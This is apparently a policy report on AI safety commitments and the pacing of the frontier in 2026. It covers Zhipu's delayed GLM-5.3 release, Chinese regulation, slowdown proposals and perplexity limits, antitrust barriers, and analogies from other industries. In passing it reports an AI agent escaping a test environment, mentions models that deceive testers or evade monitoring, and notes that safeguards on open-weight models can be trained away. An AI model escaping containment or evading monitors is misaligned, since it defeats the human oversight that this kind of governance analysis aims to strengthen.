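The alliance has also led a pledge on the safety of AI agents, which thirteen Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

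### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Zhipu's conduct in August 2026 came closest to what a Chinese company promised in Seoul. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a second test, of developing exploits for real flaws, it ranked behind only those two among the models Zhipu compared.

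Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's capabilities. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

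The delay gave defenders only a temporary advantage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Anyone can run the model on their own computers without Zhipu's screening and monitoring, and can try to train the model to stop refusing requests.

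Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can work out the flaw by studying the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Zhipu can fairly claim to have assessed the model before release, as paragraph I of the Seoul text requires. Outsiders can't tell whether it followed paragraphs II and IV, because it has never published a threshold. If the partners had found the model more dangerous than expected, no rule Zhipu had published would have required it to keep the weights private.

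Even this much public testing is unusual in China. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found that only nine releases, or 1.1%, came with published safety results at launch (reported by Antipov, 2026, in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, on the Russian site SecurityLab). Only three of those nine sets of results covered the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and GLM-5.3's came closest to a proper evaluation of such dangers. The percentage probably exaggerates the problem, since the 857 releases must include many minor versions. It also leaves out tests that companies kept private.

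### Why no Chinese signatory has published a framework

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI apparently still haven't published safety frameworks. Five of the other seventeen signatories haven't either, so the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies. But if the eight companies without frameworks were a random selection from the twenty signatories, all three Chinese companies would be among them only about one time in twenty, so something about their situation probably contributed.

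The best-supported explanation is that Chinese regulators ask for other things. Rules from 2023 require a company to register a public chatbot and pass a security assessment before release. Concordia AI reports that regulators test the model themselves and that 302 systems had registered by the end of 2024. The assessments mainly cover matters such as political content, discrimination and users' rights. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that the rules mostly don't address catastrophic risks, and recommends that regulators make safety frameworks compulsory. In September 2026, a government-backed standards committee published guidance that covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from test environments, but Antipov notes that the guidance sets no binding thresholds.

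A company that has satisfied its regulator may see little reason to write another document for foreigners. The Future of Life Institute found a similar attitude at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and criticised all three for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance.

Chinese companies also tend to keep safety work private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and judged two of them high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most results from the institute's safety tests are anonymous. This is good evidence that some testing happens privately, but it explains missing test results better than missing frameworks, because a company can publish a framework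 without revealing its test results.

Later events count against Singer's suggestion about red lines, which could also apply here. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework that other developers could use as a model. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Since a state-backed laboratory was able to publish red lines, Zhipu probably can too.

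Open weights may be a further obstacle. A company that publishes weights can't rely on filters or withdraw a model later, so a threshold set honestly would force it to withhold models sooner. Zhipu's admission about GLM-5.3 shows that the company understands this. But Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA have each published open-weight models and a safety framework.

Lack of staff is a weak excuse for Zhipu and MiniMax, the two companies still competing, not to publish a safety framework. Magic, a small American start-up, published one. Zhipu and MiniMax have since prepared documents for selling shares to the public, which Concordia AI welcomed in *AI Safety in China #25* as a new source on how the companies talk about safety. Companies that can produce those documents can also write a safety framework, especially since they could copy from the Shanghai laboratory's.

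### What a Chinese company's signature adds

A signature does give outsiders a text to cite. Zhipu has publicly promised to set thresholds and hold back a model it can't make safe, while critics of Moonshot have no such promise to point to. Zhipu has also been more open than its Chinese rivals, answering the Future of Life Institute's latest survey when Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

It is hard to find evidence that signing the Seoul commitments affects what companies do. MiniMax signed but has published no safety framework. Moonshot didn't sign, yet it weakened its model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. Zhipu, which also signed, delayed GLM-5.3, but it gave the model's abilities as its reason, and a company with the same worries could have delayed a release without signing. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but they give no reason to think that persuading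 Moonshot to sign would change much by itself.

A Chinese company's promise also depends on its government's continued approval. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. By late October, Concordia AI was analysing new export controls on AI. The US government has put similar pressure on American companies, so the two countries differ in degree.

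The state could also make the promises stronger. Beijing backs the domestic pledge but not the Seoul text, which is the only one of the two with a rule for holding a model back. If Chinese regulators adopted the recommendation of Zhang and colleagues and required frameworks with thresholds, the requirement would apply to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba whether or not they had signed anything. Simply adding eight companies to the Seoul list instead would make that voluntary agreement harder to sustain, because more companies would have to trust one another. Until regulators act, a Chinese company's signature mainly shows what the company thinks it ought to do, and foreign governments would be unwise to rely on it when deciding how much restraint to ask of their own developers.

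## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down

In Seoul each company promised to stop work on a model whose risks it couldn't contain, but the text doesn't provide for companies to stop together. A company that stops alone loses sales and influence while its rivals carry on. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause and gave this as a reason. Later that year the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began to argue that the leading developers should slow down together.

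### Calls for a shared slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on arms control agreements for intermediate-range missiles. It said all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

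The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the subject more pressing. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research.

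OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. This time it stopped both training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop when something goes wrong, but each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes in pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

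### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, while the United States sought coordination with China and kept its export controls.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology can be built safely, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants development to continue, but more slowly.

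Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller-scale research continued.

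The company also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Testing during those two weeks could reveal a serious flaw before the model helps design its successor.

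In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is surely right for Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

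One group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would slow AI progress by three days. This is a modelled forecast that depends on assumptions about how quickly the whole field advances. Such a small effect is plausible, though, because Anthropic's rivals did not stop, and one of them may reach a given capability first anyway. Anthropic can also apply what it learns from smaller experiments to the model it trains in January.

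The estimate measures only one kind of benefit. If better security prevents the theft of the model in March, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it didn't postpone anything. But as a way of slowing the field, the delay hurts Anthropic and benefits everyone else very little, which is the usual problem when one company holds back alone.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal aimed at this problem. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

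Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the level of the first limit, the body that would check compliance, or the consequences of a breach. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, an online commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since a limit that moves only when a developer has met a condition can still stop a developer who hasn't met it. But the condition has to be specific, and "sufficient safeguards" could turn out to be as easy to stretch as the thresholds in the Seoul frameworks, where each company assesses itself.

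The proposal is more specific about how to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Constantin quotes the company as calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage by giving each possible token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens.

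Suppose a test passage has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. If a better model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, the product is 1/8 and the perplexity is 2. Real tests use the same calculation on far more text. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which falls from about 1.39 to 0.69 in this example.

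Companies could agree, for example, not to train any model below a perplexity of 3 on a particular set of texts until researchers had a reliable way to detect a model that was deceiving its monitors. A developer whose model had a perplexity of 4 could keep training it until it reached 3, but would then have to wait, however much money it had for more training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested common limits of this kind the week before and published his company's scores, although they help rivals see where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's explanation that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern.

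In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend for METR to the log-perplexity scores of 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. At the new rate, a limit that once looked seven years away could be one year away, so companies that want to agree on a limit have less time to do it.

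### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He accepted that loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

It misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. This can improve a model enormously, and pretraining loss doesn't register it. Two summaries of Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give his examples from OpenAI's models:

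| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set just below o3's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A limit on it would give companies a reason to make their models look bad, whereas they want them to look good on ordinary benchmarks. Kaplan argued that a company could change its training so that loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict any passage containing a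 Z very badly. If it assigned a probability of one in a billion to one token in every hundred, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.2, which would hide more than a year of progress even at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise during this training, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

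Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances beyond pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose over time at about 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If so, the limit would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if companies put all their effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

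Larsen and colleagues concluded that such a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and that it could be part of a better scheme. Kaplan similarly recommends also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger, but they are harder to measure than perplexity, and companies could dispute the results.

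### What the proposals ask of governments

Amodei asks for more from governments than OpenAI does in its November proposal. He wants an American law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He thinks states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points and noted that Amodei also backs three chip bills intended to preserve the American lead.

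Altman and Brockman address other developers first and leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI has asked for government action elsewhere. Altman and Pachocki described an international organisation in June, and Altman pressed the UN Security Council for shared standards in September. OpenAI hasn't explained how limits agreed between companies would become rules that an international body could enforce.

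The AI Futures Project has proposed an elaborate international plan, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation. This would be quicker than negotiating with China and would also solve a legal problem that any private agreement to slow down would face.

### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

Competitors usually can't legally agree to produce less. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. If three chatbot companies agreed to release nothing new until next summer, subscribers would pay the same fee for a weaker product than they would have had if the companies had kept competing. American courts treat a plain agreement between rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself, whatever reasons the companies give. Executives can go to prison for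 it, and customers who sue successfully collect three times their losses.

Courts treat safety standards more leniently. Companies that adopt the same test for biological risk still compete on price, quality and how soon they pass, so courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A standard can still be illegal if companies abuse it to exclude a rival. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

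A promise not to release a model until it passes a safety test looks like a standard, while a promise that nobody will train past a certain perplexity before July looks more like a limit on output. A court might still find the second promise unusual enough to examine its effects before condemning it, but the companies might not be able to defend it by saying it was for safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

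Companies have some legal ways to pursue a slowdown. Each can decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. Kaplan says companies could adopt Pachocki's limits individually, which is legally safer than signing an agreement but makes the limits easier to abandon. Rivals can also lobby together for a law. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

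### The subscribers' suit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The claim looks weak on those facts. A 2007 Supreme Court decision requires plaintiffs to point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, beyond similar behaviour and a bare assertion that the defendants conspired. Public essays in favour of slowing down are some evidence that companies wanted an agreement, but Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models four days after the suit, which is evidence against their having agreed to hold back. An explicit pact on perplexity would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

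Amodei had already asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. He is right about much of that work, including publishing test methods, inviting outside evaluators and pausing alone. The waiver matters more for OpenAI's own proposal in November that competitors agree on limits.

A full exemption from antitrust law would normally have to come from Congress. The Justice Department can decide not to prosecute, but that doesn't stop subscribers from suing. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether a pause in AI training would qualify is uncertain.

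Official guidance would offer companies less protection but could come sooner. The antitrust agencies could explain which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful, as they did in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Neither the guidance nor the department's answer binds a court in a private suit, though a judge may give the agencies' opinion some weight.

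Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). A good argument for their position is that an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown could also shelter companies that wanted to delay expensive upgrades or keep out a new competitor. Guidance is probably enough for exchanging test results and agreeing on standards, but companies would be much safer with a statute if they wanted to set a fixed limit that binds several rivals.

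Even a US statute allowing AI companies to agree to a pause would protect them only in the United States. The European Union's competition rules expressly cover agreements that limit "technical development", but exempt those whose benefits meet certain conditions. The European Commission could therefore still investigate a pause that was legal under US law.

### A six-month pause with one company missing

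Suppose the companies overcome these obstacles and all the signatories at the frontier pause for six months. One capable developer has not signed and is three months behind, roughly where Moonshot was in early December 2026. For simplicity, assume that every developer still working advances at the same speed, with capability measured in months of progress relative to the best model on the day the pause begins.

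| Months since the pause began | Signatories | Non-signatory | Best model if nobody had paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The non-signatory catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the signatories resume work after six. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at level 4. A signatory would have built one in month 4 without the pause, but instead the non-signatory builds the first one in month 7. The signatories have given up six months of progress to delay the danger by three months, and the company that has the dangerous model first has made no commitment. Any safety methods the signatories developed during the pause help only if that company uses them.

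A three-month pause would have delayed the danger just as long, and the signatories would have resumed work level with their rival. Working at half speed for six months, which is about what Ivanov's estimate implies for a limit on perplexity, would have caused the same delay. The signatories would have reached level 3 in month 6, as the non-signatory caught up. Slowing down can therefore achieve as much as stopping, with less disadvantage to the signatories, when a non-signatory is close behind.

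The result changes if the non-signatory has been copying the leaders' methods and slows to half speed once it has nobody to follow. It then reaches only level 1.5 by month 6. The signatories overtake it in month 9 and build the dangerous model in month 10, so the pause delays the danger by the full six months.

A longer lead has a similar effect. If the non-signatory started nine months behind, it would still be three months behind at the end. Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, which helps explain why he combines pacing with export controls on chips. But Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a country that proposes slowing down together while restricting their access to chips is trying to keep them in second place.

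The most reliable improvement is for the non-signatory to stop too, either by joining or because its home government orders it to. All the companies are then delayed by six months, so the danger arrives six months later and their relative positions stay the same. A summary from Fudan University describes a similar proposal, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would pause simultaneously under effective verification.

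If a rival company didn't sign, the signatories could agree to resume as soon as it caught up, just as some companies already let themselves loosen safeguards when a rival does. But they would need to know when it had caught up. If it did so in month 3 but kept its new model private until month 5, the signatories would restart two months behind. Embedded evaluators couldn't have warned them, because a company outside the agreement has no duty to let evaluators in.

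## How agreements between companies have worked in other industries

Competitors in other industries have also promised to restrain themselves, and some of those promises are old enough to have results. Four cases show how such promises work under different conditions. American chemical companies made a promise with no real penalty for breaking it, and added outside auditors later. Clothing brands signed a contract that trade unions could enforce. Companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen what they sell, while some rivals did not. The makers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer came under a treaty.

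| | Companies | Who checked | What a breach cost | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | About 180 around 2000 | The companies themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion in theory | Compare members with non-members, using emissions reports required by law |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing) | 40 at first, 220 by 2015 | Independent inspectors | Arbitration, and $2.3 million for one brand | Read the inspection reports; unions could bring claims |
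| Gene synthesis screening | 5 in 2009, dozens later | The companies themselves | Loss of membership | Place test orders |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | About 20 large producers, bound through their governments | Governments | Penalties under national law, and trade bans on countries that stayed out | Measure the chemicals in the air |

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Companies had to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and a company could comply by using less office paper. Every year each company graded its own progress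 and its chief executive signed the result. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so the researchers could follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, until 1996. Members made up about a tenth of the firms but owned roughly a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

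Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, though few firms joined or left, which limited what that test could detect. None of their tests showed that membership had sped up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate.

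Members weren't very open either. In 1992, a consumer group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies the facilities had promised to make public. Only about one in ten answered them all (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014).

The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller effect, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One possible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people. By the same reasoning, an AI company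 has a stronger motive of its own to protect its model's weights from theft than to stop strangers from misusing the model.

Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to obtain it by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't prove that there was no effect, but the certifiers examined management practices, and a company with excellent procedures can still have an unambitious target. The auditors that six AI companies must hire by 31 December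 could face the same difficulty.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, is more positive. It reports that its members' worker safety rate is three times better than its figure for the chemical industry overall. That comparison can't separate the programme's effect from differences in what the companies make and how large they are.

Responsible Care does appear to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up the programme. A pledge can therefore benefit its signatories even if their conduct barely changes, which is a reason not to treat a long list of signatures as evidence of safety.

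Of the four cases, this one is the most like the Seoul commitments. In both, companies set their own targets, judge their own compliance and face no fine. The main difference is in the available data, which makes the AI companies harder to assess. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made every large facility report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Nobody has a comparable record of dangerous capabilities or skipped tests across the AI industry.

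King and Lenox contrasted the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, whose safety institute seems to have been much more successful. There were fewer operators, they competed less, and a government regulator could act on what the institute found. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### The Bangladesh Accord

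In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed a five-year contract on factory safety. The first signatories included 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now runs the scheme.

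The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (Clean Clothes Campaign, 2013) sets out what happens when, for example, a factory has no fire doors. The chief inspector, who cannot work for any company, union or factory, writes a report within two weeks and publishes it within six. Every signatory brand that buys from the factory must then require it to install the doors by a deadline. The brand must also make sure the factory can afford the work, by agreeing suitable prices or finding loans or other help. If the factory still refuses, the brand must warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Under a later version, International Accord (2023), such a factory can be declared ineligible to supply any signatory, so it can't replace one signatory's business with another's.

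Unions can bring a claim against a brand that neglects its part. A committee with equal numbers from each side and a chair from the International Labour Organization decides the dispute by majority vote within 21 days. Either party can appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country can enforce the award. Each brand also paid up to $500,000 a year for the inspectors.

The unions used this procedure against two brands in 2016. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear both claims. Both brands settled before the hearing, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract. One paid $2.3 million. In IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), one of the two claimants said that none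 of that brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the case began, and all still had at least one high-risk hazard. In the following year, one supplier raised its share of completed repairs from about 50% to more than 90%, though many others stayed near 50%.

The settlement put $2 million into repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 each, a modest sum for a multinational. The tribunal also kept the brands' names confidential, so neither lost customers over the case. Still, the threat seems to have prompted some factories to act. The procedure took about eighteen months, a delay that a garment factory can accommodate better than an AI developer planning to release its next model within months.

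The trade publication Just Style reported that by January 2020 factories had completed 91% of the repairs from the first round of inspections. The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body run by brands, unions and factory owners, took over the inspections that June. The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, reported that unions considered the council weaker because factory owners had no legal obligation to it. Brands have nevertheless kept signing binding contracts with the unions, and the International Accord had 300 brand signatories by September 2026, more than ever before.

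International Accord's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories in Bangladesh as of 30 June. Inspectors had found 156,325 hazards and confirmed that 81% had been fixed. Factories have joined and inspectors have added new findings since 2020, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that standards have slipped. The last repairs are the slowest. In November 2025, only 655 of 1,881 factories had completed every repair on their first list, and the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) attributes this mainly to fire alarms and sprinklers.

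There is no group of similar factories without the Accord to compare these with, but the Accord can be compared with a parallel effort by governments. In 2013 Bangladesh, the European Union and the International Labour Organization agreed a Sustainability Compact on labour rights and factory safety. The Compact was a political statement, whereas the companies' agreement had inspectors, deadlines and arbitrators. *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) draws on interviews with people across the industry and credits the Accord with substantial achievements on safety, particularly relative to the Compact. This is good evidence against the view that only states can make an agreement work.

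The scheme is also evidence against putting too much weight on having few members, since more than 200 brands kept it going. They probably did so because the contract bound each brand separately. A brand that pays for fire doors gets a safer supplier whatever its rivals do, whereas an AI company that withholds a dangerous model gains little if a rival releases one.

The Seoul commitments have almost nothing in common with the Accord except that companies signed both. For promises such as testing before release, AI companies could copy the Accord's inspectors, its arbitration and a right like the unions' to bring claims. The comparison is also weaker because the brands were mostly promising to make other companies change. Factories had to install the sprinklers, and a brand could threaten to take its orders elsewhere if they didn't. Nobody has that leverage over OpenAI or Google, except perhaps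 a very large customer.

### Gene synthesis screening

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences that laboratories send them. The same service could help someone assemble a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to a common screening protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and ask an expert to review anything suspicious. They can refuse an order and report it to the authorities.

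The consortium has since grown to several dozen members, which by its own estimate have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That share doesn't measure safety, because a customer whom members turn away can still try a company that doesn't screen. Non-members can sell whatever their national law allows, and they save the cost of having experts review orders. Some laboratories also own machines that print short pieces of DNA on site.

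Members also make mistakes. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including members of the consortium, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless as delivered, and nobody has a good estimate of how many dangerous orders screening has stopped or discouraged. The test is therefore better evidence of how easily a determined expert could get round the system than of the system's overall value.

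The companies can at least update their methods quickly. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers worked with the software's suppliers on a fix before publishing. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Governments built on the companies' protocol but were slow to require it. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain also published voluntary guidance in 2024.

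This case has the same gap as the Seoul list, which leaves out Moonshot and other leading developers. The gap is probably more serious for AI, because a DNA company that starts screening late can still refuse new orders, but a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to it. The American purchasing rule shows how a government could put pressure on non-signatories without a treaty, by refusing to buy from AI companies that have no safety framework, though this would do little about a free model from abroad.

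### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, made roughly a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it said publicly that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that their damage to the ozone layer endangered health.

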